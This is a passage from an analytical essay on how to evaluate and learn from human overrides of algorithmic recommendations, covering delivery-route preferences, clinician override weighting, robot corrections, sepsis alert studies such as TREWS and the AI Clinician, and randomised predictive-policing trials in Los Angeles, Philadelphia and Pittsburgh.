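The routes drivers prefer are not necessarily cheaper for the company. In the comparison by Cook and colleagues, drivers' routes took an average of 204 minutes of driving, 12.9% longer than the quickest possible routes. In *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics*, Shao and Cheng (2023) warn that drivers who change a route may use more fuel, take longer to deliver, or disrupt the order in which workers packed the van.

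*A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (Mesa, Montoya and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the quickest route found takes 172 minutes and the recorded route takes 177. The paper calls the recorded route the driver's in one place and Amazon's plan in another. A third route takes 174.5 minutes and is more like the recorded route than the quickest one is.

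Their solution is to treat speed and resemblance to past routes as two separate objectives. The program searches for routes that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on the other, and a manager chooses among them. A manager might give a new driver a familiar route, as long as it doesn't exceed the driver's working hours.

The program found at least two such routes in about 80% of cases. In these cases, the most familiar route took an average of 10 minutes longer than the quickest, although the difference exceeded half an hour for 47 routes. Mesa and colleagues note that their search concentrates on quick routes, so it may have missed slower routes that are more familiar.

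Two objectives make the conflict visible but don't show whether the extra minutes are worth it. Past routes are also an imperfect guide to preference, since drivers may dislike routes they had to follow.

Driving is also only part of the time a route takes. Merchán and colleagues report that the average route takes 8.1 hours, of which drivers spend 4.5 hours making deliveries. The drivers' routes took about 23 minutes longer to drive than the quickest ones. A driver could make up that time by cutting delivery time by 9%, perhaps by parking once for several stops. The data include only the planned time for each delivery, so they can't show whether drivers did this. The slower routes may therefore reflect useful knowledge, a preference that costs the company money, or Amazon's own plan.

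### Overrides as votes between two actions

Preference learning uses less of the operator's behaviour than imitation does. When a clinician rejects a recommended drug and refers the patient to a specialist, the system records that the clinician preferred the referral to the drug. From many such comparisons, it estimates how valuable each action is. Companies train chatbots in a similar way, by asking people which of two answers is better.

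A rejection is useful for teaching the system only if the log also records what the clinician did instead. A modification can be more informative. If the system recommends 10 milligrams of a drug and the clinician gives 5, the record shows that the drug was acceptable and that the dose should be lower.

Singh and colleagues add the clinician's skill to a standard preference model. The probability that a clinician prefers action a′ to the recommendation r is

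P = σ(β(κ) × [R(a′) − R(r)])

R is the value of an action for this patient under the clinic's payment contract. The function σ turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, large positive numbers approach 100%, and large negative numbers approach 0%. κ is the clinician's skill in this area of medicine, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both constants in β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ are positive, so β rises with skill.

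Suppose the drug is worth one unit more than a referral. A clinician with a β of 4 overrides the recommendation about 2% of the time, and one with a β of 1 overrides it 27% of the time. The model therefore treats a skilled clinician's override as much stronger evidence against the drug.

### How a sound recommendation disappears

Singh and colleagues use this model to address what they call suppression bias, where a system learns to stop giving correct advice because operators find it hard to carry out. In their example, a system advises 50 primary care clinicians to start patients on an SGLT2 inhibitor, the heart-failure drug described earlier. The drug is right for these patients, but 35 of the clinicians aren't confident enough to start it and refer the patients to a cardiologist instead.

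If the system counts everyone equally, the tally is 35 votes for referral and 15 for the drug, so it ranks referral higher and stops recommending the drug. Clinicians can then no longer accept or reject that recommendation, so the log contains no new evidence that could correct the mistake. The override rate also falls, which makes the system look better.

Counting skilled clinicians more heavily can prevent this. Skill enters the training formula twice, once in the probability and once as a weight on each record, so a clinician with twice the β has four times the influence when the two actions seem about equally good. If the 15 clinicians who accept the drug have twice the β of the 35 others, they count as 60 votes, and the system keeps recommending it. If their β is only one and a half times as high, they count as about 34 votes, slightly too few to keep the recommendation.

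However, the preference model doesn't fit its own example well. If the drug is better than referral, the formula can't give any clinician an override rate above 50%, because low skill only moves the choice closer to random. But clinicians who have never started a drug avoid it. In another illustration, Singh and colleagues imagine override rates of 15% among experienced internists, 55% among mid-career nurse practitioners and 80% among those early in their careers. A model could explain these rates better if it included how difficult each clinician finds it to start the drug, separately from how much the drug helps the patient.

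When clinicians override a recommendation because they lack the skill to follow it, the system should support them rather than change the recommendation. Singh and colleagues propose showing less experienced clinicians the relevant test results, a dosing schedule and a date for the next blood test alongside the advice. This could help the 35 clinicians start the drug, whereas reweighting their votes only stops the system from learning the wrong lesson.

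### Estimating value and skill together

The clinicians' skill is unknown at first, so Singh and colleagues propose that the system estimate skill and value in turn. The system first holds its value estimates fixed and gives high skill ratings to clinicians whose choices those estimates predict well. It then holds the skill ratings fixed and re-estimates the values, giving more weight to skilled clinicians. It repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

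Singh and colleagues report no results from this method. They write that validation is under way, and the override rates in their examples are illustrative.

The method may well be unable to separate skill from value using the log alone. Suppose the system starts by treating all 50 clinicians as equally skilled. It estimates that referral is better, because 35 of them chose it. It then rates those 35 as highly skilled, because its estimate predicts their choices well, and gives low ratings to the 15 who prescribed the drug. The next estimate favours referral even more strongly.

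Now suppose the system starts by giving the 15 clinicians twice the β of the others, perhaps because they have more experience. It infers that the drug is better, and the next round of skill ratings seems to confirm this. The log is the same in both cases, so the initial guess about who is skilled determines the result.

Singh and colleagues suggest basing that guess on credentials, specialty and years of experience. They recognise that the method is circular and could reproduce a bias that many clinicians share. To guard against this, they propose checking the finished model against patient outcomes in data kept out of training. If the actions it favours are associated with worse outcomes, engineers reject the model and start again with stronger assumptions about skill.

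This check can be misleading if clinicians refer their sickest patients, and outcomes may be missing for patients who change insurers or go to a hospital outside the network.

Singh and colleagues argue that skill and value can be separated only if clinicians differ in skill. That is necessary, but the example shows that it isn't enough. A clinician who rejects the drug for every patient may lack skill, or may believe that cardiologists should always make this decision, and the log would look the same. A clinic could learn more by training such clinicians to start the drug. If they then prescribe it, they probably rejected it before because they lacked skill. If they still refuse, they probably disagree with the advice.

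Giving more weight to skilled clinicians' overrides also gives more weight to any mistake they share. Singh and colleagues describe an organisation that has taught its clinicians to make too few cardiology referrals. The system learns from their overrides and stops suggesting referrals, including for the few patients who need one. When those patients get worse, nothing in the record connects their decline to the missing advice. The system could also learn to treat patients from minority groups differently without a medical reason if respected clinicians do so. Singh and colleagues say a system needs protection against this before anyone uses it at scale.

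### Learning from inconsistent corrections to robots

Robotics researchers have tested methods that don't assume human corrections are reliable. In their experiments, a person watches a robot attempt a task and takes control if something seems to be going wrong. Some learning methods treat this kind of override as an exact sign that the robot's last action was bad.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, measured how consistently operators time their interventions. They collected 100 videos of robots failing at 52 tasks and asked two operators to watch each one five times and mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For one of the operators, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. Because the videos were the same each time, new information about the robot can't explain the differences.

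The robot gets 10 points for completing the task and loses one point for the action just before a person takes control. If the person reacts late, the penalty goes to the wrong action.

GAINS, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, estimates the range of results each action might lead to, rather than just the average, without trying to work out which interventions were late. The robot then considers several actions and chooses the one with the best results in the lower part of its range. Suppose one action earns 10 points half the time and loses one point the other half, while another always earns 4. The first has the better average, 4.5, but a robot using GAINS would tend to choose the second because the worse half of its results is much better.

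Zhang and colleagues compared GAINS with other methods on four simulated tasks. GAINS succeeded in 94% of trials at arranging boxes, a lead of 44% over RLIF, which treats each intervention as an exact signal. When they removed the cautious choice of actions from GAINS, its success rate on this task fell by 13.4% and safety violations rose. On two easier tasks, picking up a cube and opening a cabinet, AWAC did about as well as GAINS and learned faster than the other methods. AWAC partly imitates the corrections, so it works well when they are good.

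The corrections in the simulations were unusually good because a trained program made them, although people decided when to step in. These experiments therefore test inconsistent timing but provide little evidence about bad corrections. Zhang and colleagues had also used GAINS to train the correcting program for arranging boxes and straightening a rope, the two tasks on which GAINS had its clearest lead. Every method received corrections from the same program, but those corrections may have suited GAINS best.

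The tests on real robots are more convincing because people made the corrections. GAINS learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug with over 90% success after 35 to 60 minutes of training. By the end, it completed both tasks faster than people had in the demonstrations. RLIF did poorly with the USB plug, perhaps because the operator couldn't see the socket well enough to step in at the right moment.

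A robot that only imitated its operators would have struggled to become faster than them. The robot in GAINS could do so because it also earned points for completing the task, which showed whether its actions worked even when the corrections were badly timed. It could try again within minutes, whereas a clinical system may have to wait months for an outcome and can't give the same patient both the drug and the referral to see which works better.

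## Telling the effect of the advice from the effect of the action

To find out whether a recommendation helps, researchers have to compare different patients, and the answer depends heavily on which patients they compare.

### Three answers from one trial

Suppose a hospital's software recommends a drug for 2,000 patients. The hospital picks half at random and shows clinicians the recommendation only for those 1,000. Clinicians follow it for 600 patients and override it for the other 400, who are sicker. Without the drug, 10% of the less sick patients and 25% of the sicker ones die. The drug halves the risk of death for the less sick patients. For now, assume clinicians never give the drug without seeing the recommendation.

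| | Patients in each group | Deaths with advice | Deaths without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder patients | 600 | 30 (5%) | 60 (10%) |
| Sicker patients | 400 | 100 (25%) | 100 (25%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 130 (13%) | 160 (16%) |

The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of giving the advice, averaged over the clinicians who followed it and those who didn't. Here it is 16% minus 13%, or 3 percentage points. The name comes from drug trials, in which researchers group patients by the treatment they were assigned, even if they never took it.

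The complier effect is the effect of the recommended action in cases where the advice changed what the operator did. The advice changed treatment for 60% of patients, so the whole 3-point average must come from those patients. Dividing 3 by 0.6 gives 5 points, which matches the fall from 10% to 5%. Researchers can do this division without knowing which patients in the group without advice would have got the drug.

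In the raw comparison, 5% of patients die when their clinicians follow the advice and 25% die when their clinicians override it, so the drug seems to save 20 patients in every 100. But 15 points of that 20-point gap come from the difference in risk between milder and sicker patients, and would appear even if the drug had no effect.

The error can also make a helpful treatment look harmful, as in the earlier example where the treatment appeared to raise the risk of death because clinicians gave it only to sicker patients.

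A hospital that chose the result with the strongest statistical evidence would choose the raw comparison, which is wrong. With 1,000 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the raw comparison is roughly 15 to 25 points, well above zero. The interval is roughly 0 to 6 points for the intention-to-treat effect and 0 to 10 for the complier effect.

### Dividing by the change in treatment

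Economists call the random choice in this trial an instrument, meaning something that changes the action but has no other connection with the outcome. The general formula is

complier effect = (difference in outcomes) / (difference in the share who get the action)

Both differences compare the group with advice to the group without it. The denominator equals the compliance rate only if nobody gets the action without advice. Suppose clinicians would have given the drug to 200 of the 600 milder patients anyway. Deaths without advice fall to 150, so the advice now lowers the death rate by only 2 percentage points. It raises the share of patients on the drug from 20% to 60%, so the estimated effect of the drug is still 2 / 0.4 = 5 points. Dividing by the 60% compliance rate would give 3.3, which is too low.

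McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, apply this kind of reasoning to software that advises people. They consider what an operator would decide under each possible recommendation, and with none. For the formula to give the complier effect, four things must be true:

- Chance decides which cases get the advice.
- The advice changes the action in at least some cases.
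- The advice never pushes anyone away from the recommended action.
- The advice affects the outcome only through the action.

Random selection meets the first condition, and we can test the second by comparing how often each group gets the drug. The second can fail if an alert comes too late. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, a widely used sepsis model made by the records company Epic reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients. The figure fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before they ordered a blood culture. Clinicians may agree with many of the later alerts, but they would probably have treated those patients anyway.

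The third condition, which McLaughlin and Spiess call monotonicity, rules out the "contrarian" decisions described earlier. Suppose 100 of the sicker patients have doctors who would prescribe the drug only if they hadn't seen the recommendation. If the drug halves these patients' risk too, the difference in deaths shrinks to 1.75 points and the difference in treatment to 50 points, so the formula gives 3.5 points. That isn't the effect on anybody, because the drug lowers the risk by 5 points for the milder patients and by 12.5 for these 100.

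The formula also assumes that advice about one patient doesn't change how clinicians treat another. Suppose the 200 milder patients who got the drug without advice got it because their clinicians had seen it recommended for others. The data look the same as before, and the complier effect is still 5. But the measured 2-point effect of the advice is too small, because the hospital would lose the full 3 points if it switched the software off. Giving advice to some wards and not others reduces this problem, and randomised police trials do something similar with whole districts.

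A complier effect is also specific to one version of the software. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people's response to a recommendation depends partly on how the system makes recommendations in general. A manager will probably take "hire this person" less seriously from a program that recommends almost every applicant. If an update changes how often the software recommends the drug, clinicians may follow its advice for a different group of patients, and the drug may help that group more or less.

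### Alerts that draw attention to the patient

The fourth condition, that advice affects the outcome only through the action, is the hardest to defend in a hospital. A clinician who rejects the recommended drug has still opened the patient's chart, and may order a test or ask a nurse to check on the patient more often.

Suppose this extra attention lowers the sicker patients' risk from 25% to 22%, although none of them gets the drug. Deaths with advice fall from 130 to 118, and the intention-to-treat effect rises to 4.2 points, which is a correct estimate of the advice's effect. But dividing it by 0.6 gives 7 points, which overstates the drug's 5-point effect on the milder patients because it includes the benefit of the nurses' extra attention to the sicker ones.

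Answering alerts can also keep staff from the sicker patients. If that raises those patients' risk to 27%, the formula gives only 3.7 points.

Sepsis alerts may help mainly by drawing staff attention to the condition. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a 2022 meta-analysis, found lower mortality with automated alerts and attributed this mainly to greater staff awareness of sepsis. The benefit was smaller in intensive care than in emergency departments and general wards. The paper suggests this is because intensive-care units already monitor patients closely, which fits the attention explanation.

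Some alerts bypass the bedside clinician's decision. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of an alert that automatically calls a hospital's rapid response team. Fewer inpatients died with the system in place, and the team was active more often. The team may do many different things when it arrives, so researchers can't attribute the lower mortality to any single drug or procedure. They could treat the team's visit as the action, but only if the alert doesn't also change what the ward's own staff do.

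One way to separate the two effects is to add a third group, in which clinicians are asked to review the patient but get no recommendation. The difference between this group and the group that gets full advice would show what the recommendation adds beyond the extra attention to the patient.

### Deploying, retraining and raising compliance

A hospital deciding whether to use the software needs the intention-to-treat effect. In the original example, showing the recommendation prevents 30 deaths per 1,000 patients. This figure includes the effects of overrides and of any extra attention or distraction. But it applies only where clinicians follow the advice as often as they did in the trial. If clinicians elsewhere follow it for half as many of the milder patients, showing the recommendation prevents 15 deaths per 1,000.

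Engineers retraining the software need to know the drug's effect. The 3-point figure understates it, and the raw log would make the drug look four times as good as it is. The complier effect of 5 points is the right figure for patients like the 600. Randomly withholding some recommendations after deployment would keep providing data to estimate this effect.

A hospital that wants clinicians to follow more of the advice needs to know what the drug would do for the 400 patients who didn't get it. Neither the intention-to-treat effect nor the complier effect measures this. If the drug would halve these patients' 25% risk of death, full compliance would prevent another 50 deaths, but if it would raise their risk to 30%, full compliance would cause 20 more. The trial's data would be identical in both cases, because none of these patients took the drug.

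We can multiply the 5-point complier effect by the 400 overridden cases, and conclude that overrides caused 20 deaths, only if the clinicians' reasons for overriding had nothing to do with how well the drug would work. A better test would randomise something that raises compliance, such as a call from a pharmacist, and compare deaths between patients whose clinicians got the call and those whose clinicians didn't.

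The raw comparison is not enough to answer any of these questions. It can still help investigators decide what to examine, since a 25% death rate among overridden cases shows that clinicians are withholding the drug from patients in serious danger.

### Promptly confirmed sepsis alerts

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, looks for signs of sepsis in patients' records and asks clinicians to evaluate each alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the system produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them, and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or about 10,700.

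The best-known study of patient outcomes, by Adams and colleagues, covered more than 590,000 patients. Adams and colleagues looked at 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they had started antibiotics, and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. They didn't compare patients with and without the system. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those with prompt confirmation, after adjustment for how the patients presented and how ill they were.

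The adjustments make this comparison much better than the 20-point one in the example. Leaving out patients already on antibiotics also removes many whose doctors had recognised sepsis themselves. But the comparison is still between followed and unfollowed advice, so it is reliable only if the records contain every important difference between the two groups.

The data may not capture every difference between cases with fast and slow responses to alerts. Clinicians might take longer to confirm sepsis in a patient with vague symptoms or several other illnesses, and such a patient might do badly even with prompt treatment. A short-staffed ward might be slow to respond to alerts and slow with other care too. Both would make a fast response seem more beneficial than it is. But clinicians may respond fastest to the patients who look worst, which would make the benefit seem smaller than it is.

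To explain the whole 3.3-point difference, an unrecorded factor that raises the risk of death by 10 points would have to be 33 percentage points more common among the patients without prompt confirmation. That is a large gap to remain after adjustment, so prompt confirmation seems likely to do some good. A smaller gap could still account for much of the apparent benefit.

Even if 3.3 points is exactly right, it isn't the effect of installing TREWS. Suppose clinicians promptly confirm 60% of alerts for patients with sepsis, but would have treated a third of those patients just as early without an alert. The alerts then speed up care for 40% of all the alerted patients with sepsis, so the average benefit across that whole group is 1.3 points, plus or minus any effect of diverting clinicians' attention.

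Later accounts often lose these distinctions. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, reports lower mortality when clinicians acted within three hours than with "unaddressed alerts". But the comparison group also included patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed later. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a "prospective multisite trial". The researchers did follow patients prospectively, as they came into hospital, but did not randomise the alerts.

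*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies measured what happened after hospitals began using sepsis alerts. One of the three was a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand. With the alerts, 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. The difference is an intention-to-treat effect on how quickly patients got antibiotics, not on survival.

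An effect on deaths is very hard to detect when treatment changes by only 8 points. If earlier antibiotics lowered the risk of death by 5 points for the patients who got them sooner, overall mortality would fall by only about 0.4 points. With a death rate of around 15%, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to compare followed and overridden alerts instead, but that comparison is biased, and a larger sample would not remove the bias.

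Prospective testing of any kind is still far from universal. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 evaluations of AI in emergency departments. Eight tested a system live or prospectively, and seven relied only on old records.

TREWS is now a commercial product supplied by Bayesian Health. The company announced in May 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its continuous sepsis monitor through the 510(k) process, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an additional payment for hospitals that use the device. These decisions make the system easier to adopt, but they don't provide the missing comparison of patients with and without alerts.

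### The AI Clinician and the doctors who never saw its advice

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. Its developers built it from the records of 17,083 intensive-care stays in Boston. Every four hours, it assigns a patient to one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 dose combinations, intended to maximize the chance of survival. In 2018, the developers tested it on 79,073 stays in other American units. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the recommended ones, and rose as doses moved further away in either direction.

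None of those doctors had seen the recommendations. The developers ran the program on old records, so a match meant only that a doctor had independently chosen a similar dose. The result is a raw comparison of agreement and disagreement, and does not measure the effect of giving the advice.

Earlier that year, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had shown how misleading this comparison can be. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote it. The team trained a similar program and also found that mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched its recommendations. They then repeated the analysis with a program that chose doses at random and another that never gave treatment. Both produced the same U-shaped curve, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

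Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, so mortality can be lowest where doctors and a program agree even if the program is useless. Suppose it recommends the same tiny dose to everyone. Doctors give about that much to mildly ill patients, of whom 10% die, and far more to gravely ill patients, of whom 40% die. Most of the doses recommended by the program that Gottesman and colleagues trained were small compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so the gap between recommended and actual doses mostly measured how much drug the patient had needed.

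The recommendations were also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated their sorting of patients into 100 groups from different random starting points, the resulting programs matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices, so doctors can't have been right to agree with all of them.

The AI Clinician's developers also used a second method, importance sampling, which tries to correct for the difference between what doctors did and what the program would do. It gives each patient a weight:

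weight = product over all decisions of (program's probability of the action taken) / (doctors' probability of that action)

If doctors choose the recommended dose for half of similar patients, each patient who got it counts double, to stand in for one who didn't. But a program that recommends exactly one dose at each decision gives every other dose zero probability, so a single disagreement reduces a patient's weight to zero. If doctors agree with the program half the time, only 1 patient in 8,192 will get the recommended dose at 13 decisions in a row.

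Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, but on average only 25 of them counted. Those patients were not typical, since they stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. The AI Clinician's developers tried to keep more patients by letting the program choose other doses 1% of the time. That 1% is split evenly among 24 other choices, so the program is about 2,400 times less likely to pick any one of them than the recommended dose. Patients whose doctors disagreed with the program therefore still count for very little.

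The method used a scale from −100, if everyone dies, to 100, if everyone survives. It gave doctors a median score of 56.9 and the AI Clinician 84.5. A score of 84.5 means that at most about 8% of patients would die, compared with the 16.4% who actually died in the units. Halving mortality by adjusting two treatments would be extraordinary, given how many new sepsis treatments have failed in trials.

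### What the critics and the developers disagreed about

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that the developers' own results usually rated giving no drugs above what doctors did, which they wrote "does not pass the smell test". They also argued that the method ignores hard cases. When a very ill patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score but hardly affects the program's score if it would have chosen a different treatment.

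Jeter and colleagues then re-created the program with 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. It recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They attributed part of the problem to the original program's use of four-hour periods. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a vasopressor within a single period, so the record seems to show a doctor giving the drug to someone with normal blood pressure.

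In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the re-creation used only a small part of the original data and a different model, so it couldn't show what the AI Clinician would do. They also objected that one patient proves little. Both objections are fair. They agreed that four-hour time steps were coarse and called them a compromise with the available data.

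Their answer about the no-drug policy is less convincing. They explained that the method can evaluate that policy only on patients who got no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician doesn't benefit in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. That shows its score isn't inflated for exactly the same reason, but the comparison also requires that the patients whose treatment happened to match its advice were as sick as the others, and this doesn't follow from its recommending more vasopressors.

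Komorowski and colleagues restricted the program to treatments doctors used fairly often, which makes wild recommendations less likely. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment, but in the other 237, almost a third, 5% or fewer had. They described the system as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and said it needed prospective testing first.

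In later experiments, doctors saw the program's advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) used 24 patient scenarios, some chosen because the AI Clinician's doses differed from those that doctors had given. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), doctors in a simulated intensive-care unit prescribed fluids and vasopressors, saw an AI recommendation, and could then revise the doses. They changed at least one dose in 105 of 228 trials, or 46%. Some of the recommendations were deliberately unsafe, so a high rate of change isn't necessarily good. These experiments can estimate how much advice changes treatment, which is the denominator of the complier formula. Estimating the numerator requires outcomes from real patients.

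## What field trials found when advice was only partly followed

Police and park rangers have tried software recommendations in the field, where researchers could record both what people did and what happened afterwards. In most of these trials, researchers randomly assigned who got which recommendation. But people still chose how closely to follow the recommendations, and some of the best-known results come from comparing days when they followed them more closely with days when they followed them less.

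### Los Angeles: random maps, unplanned minutes

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, by Mohler, Short and colleagues, compared the aftershock model behind PredPol with human crime analysts. The trial ran on 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013 in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. The algorithm and an analyst each marked 20 boxes, 150 metres across, where they expected burglaries and car crime. A random draw decided which map officers got that day. The maps looked alike, and officers didn't know there were two kinds. Commanders asked them to "get in the box" whenever they had time.

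Officers logged their arrival and departure on the computer in the car. The average stop lasted about 20 minutes, and officers spent about 31 minutes per box per day. Stop lengths followed the pattern expected if emergency calls ended stops at random moments, so most early departures were probably forced deviations rather than overrides.

The trial is best known for a 7.4% reduction in crime. To get this figure, Mohler and colleagues fitted a line relating each day's crimes to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On days with the algorithm's map, there was about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol. At the average patrol time, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, out of about 58.

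The random draw decided which map officers had each day, but not how many minutes they spent in the boxes. Suppose officers manage 1,100 minutes on quiet days, when eight crimes occur, and 100 minutes on busy days, when nine occur. A line fitted to those days would show one crime fewer per 1,000 minutes even if the patrols prevented nothing. Mohler and colleagues argue that randomising the days made patrol time independent of which map officers had. That seems right, but patrol time could still depend on how busy the day was.

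Busy days should distort the results for both maps similarly, so the difference between the two lines is better evidence than either line alone. The reduction was 0.47 crimes per 1,000 minutes with the analysts' maps and 0.98 with the algorithm's. The difference of 0.51 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.67. Only the algorithm's line was statistically significant by itself, but the data don't show that its boxes were better places to patrol.

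The intention-to-treat comparison ignores patrol time and simply compares the two kinds of day. The crime counts in the paper give these rates:

| Division | Crimes per day, algorithm's map | Crimes per day, analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 (346 in 62 days) | 5.6 (347 in 62 days) |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 (611 in 70 days) | 8.9 (732 in 82 days) |
| Southwest | 8.4 (981 in 117 days) | 8.4 (986 in 117 days) |

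Overall, crime was about 1% lower with the algorithm's map, give or take about 6 percentage points. If both fitted lines were right, it should have been about 4% lower, but the trial was too small to distinguish a difference of that size from none. It also had no days without a map, so it can't show what either kind of advice adds to ordinary patrolling.

There is stronger evidence that the algorithm predicts crime better than analysts do. In Kent, England, the researchers compared the two sets of predictions without giving them to officers, so patrols couldn't affect the result. The algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% of crimes in Maidstone and 6.8% in Sevenoaks, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst's. R Street, a US policy institute, writes that the software modestly reduced crime in field trials with both police forces, but the Kent test couldn't have reduced crime because officers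 didn't receive the predictions.

In the Southwest division, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of crimes on days when officers had the analyst's map and 3.9% on days when they had the algorithm's. Patrols that prevent crime would produce a drop like this, which is the label inversion described earlier, but the drop amounts to only eight crimes and could easily be due to chance.

Two of the paper's authors co-founded PredPol and three others served on its board of advisors, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

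### Philadelphia: a patrol car that was there part of the time

The Philadelphia experiment, whose ride-along notes recorded what officers thought of the software, did include districts without predictions. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, divided 20 police districts at random into four groups of five:

- Control districts carried on as usual.
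- Awareness districts told officers at roll-call where the predicted squares were.
- Marked-car districts also assigned a police car to the squares.
- Unmarked-car districts assigned a plain car, often with officers in plain clothes.

The first phase covered property crime during the day for three months. The researchers then reassigned the districts at random and spent another three months on violent crime in the evening.

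The cars had no trackers, so the researchers estimated compliance from 101 ride-alongs, noting each car's main activity every 15 minutes. They report "at least 50% saturation" of the target squares for 3.5 hours of the eight-hour shift in the property phase and 3.75 hours in the violence phase. This appears to mean that at least half of the observed cars were in their target squares during those hours. Officers may have kept to the squares more carefully with a researcher in the car. The researchers rode only in the assigned cars, so they had no estimate of how often officers in the awareness districts visited the target squares.

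The software's designers had already given up some accuracy to improve compliance. Officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring, so the program varied its top squares slightly at random. Even willing officers couldn't stay inside a square, because it was little more than a city block, often with one-way streets. Ratcliffe and colleagues therefore also counted crimes in the neighbouring squares.

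In the marked-car districts, property crime in the target areas was 31% lower than in the control districts. The 95% interval runs from 73% lower to 78% higher, so the result is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or harm. The paper reports a two-tailed p-value of 0.208, but its estimate and standard deviation imply about 0.44. Compared with the control districts, property crime was 11% higher in the awareness-only districts and 13% higher in the unmarked-car districts, and these differences could also be due to chance.

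The target areas had very little crime to prevent. The five control districts recorded only 68 property crimes in theirs during the whole phase, so a 31% reduction would mean about 21 fewer crimes. They recorded 24 crimes in the violence phase.

The awareness result is the hardest to interpret, because officers may have ignored the squares or visited them without deterring anybody. The marked-car result includes shifts when the car broke down or the officers had to leave with an arrested suspect. It is therefore a fair, though very imprecise, estimate of the effect of assigning a car, but not of keeping one there all day.

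### Pittsburgh: hot spots that officers patrolled anyway

Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, report a larger trial that also measured patrols in places the software hadn't recommended. The researchers split each of Pittsburgh's six police zones in half. Each week for a year, they gave officers six hot spots in one half, alternating halves from week to week. Three were chronic hot spots, with the most violent crime over the past year, and three were temporary ones, where a model predicted a flare-up.

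The software also picked hot spots in the half that wasn't receiving advice at the time. The researchers withheld these from the police and used them to estimate how much crime and patrolling to expect without the advice.

Police commanders wanted 45 minutes of patrol per hot spot per day, and officers averaged 35.5. Compliance was 79% by time but only 62% by number of patrols. Officers averaged 12.9 patrols a week to the recommended hot spots and 1.9 to the hot spots withheld from them. The advice added 11 patrols a week, and the other 1.9 would probably have happened without it. Among the withheld hot spots, officers visited the chronic ones about twice as often as the temporary ones, presumably because they already knew the chronic ones were dangerous.

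The recommended hot spots had 71 serious violent crimes, 25.3% fewer than the 95 in the withheld ones. Chronic hot spots accounted for 19 of the 24-crime difference. If extra patrols caused the whole difference, officers made roughly 860 of them for each crime prevented.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues report the reduction as highly significant, but that seems overconfident. Their regression includes 361,719 weekly counts, nearly all from squares where violent crime is very rare and the counts vary much less than in hot spots. With the standard deviations the paper gives for the hot spots, the 95% interval runs from about one extra crime to 49 fewer. This is still the most encouraging result from these police trials, and it is an intention-to-treat effect, so it doesn't depend on which hot spots officers chose to visit.

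The paper found that more foot patrols were associated with less violence, but more car patrols were not. Fitzpatrick and colleagues suggest that the city could get more from the programme by using only foot patrols. But this finding depends on officers' choices, because they decided whether to walk or drive and may have walked in quieter weeks.

The researchers checked whether places with more crime when recommendations were withheld got more or fewer patrols when recommendations were given, and found almost no correlation. This is reassuring about differences between places, but it doesn't rule out differences between weeks in the same place. Assigning foot and car patrols at random would rule those out.

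### Shreveport: using the map without agreeing what to do

A department can use a prediction without following the plan for acting on it. In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, gave three districts maps of blocks with a high predicted risk of property crime. Three matched control districts got maps of recent property crimes instead. Both groups had overtime money for special operations, so the trial compared two ways of choosing where to spend it.

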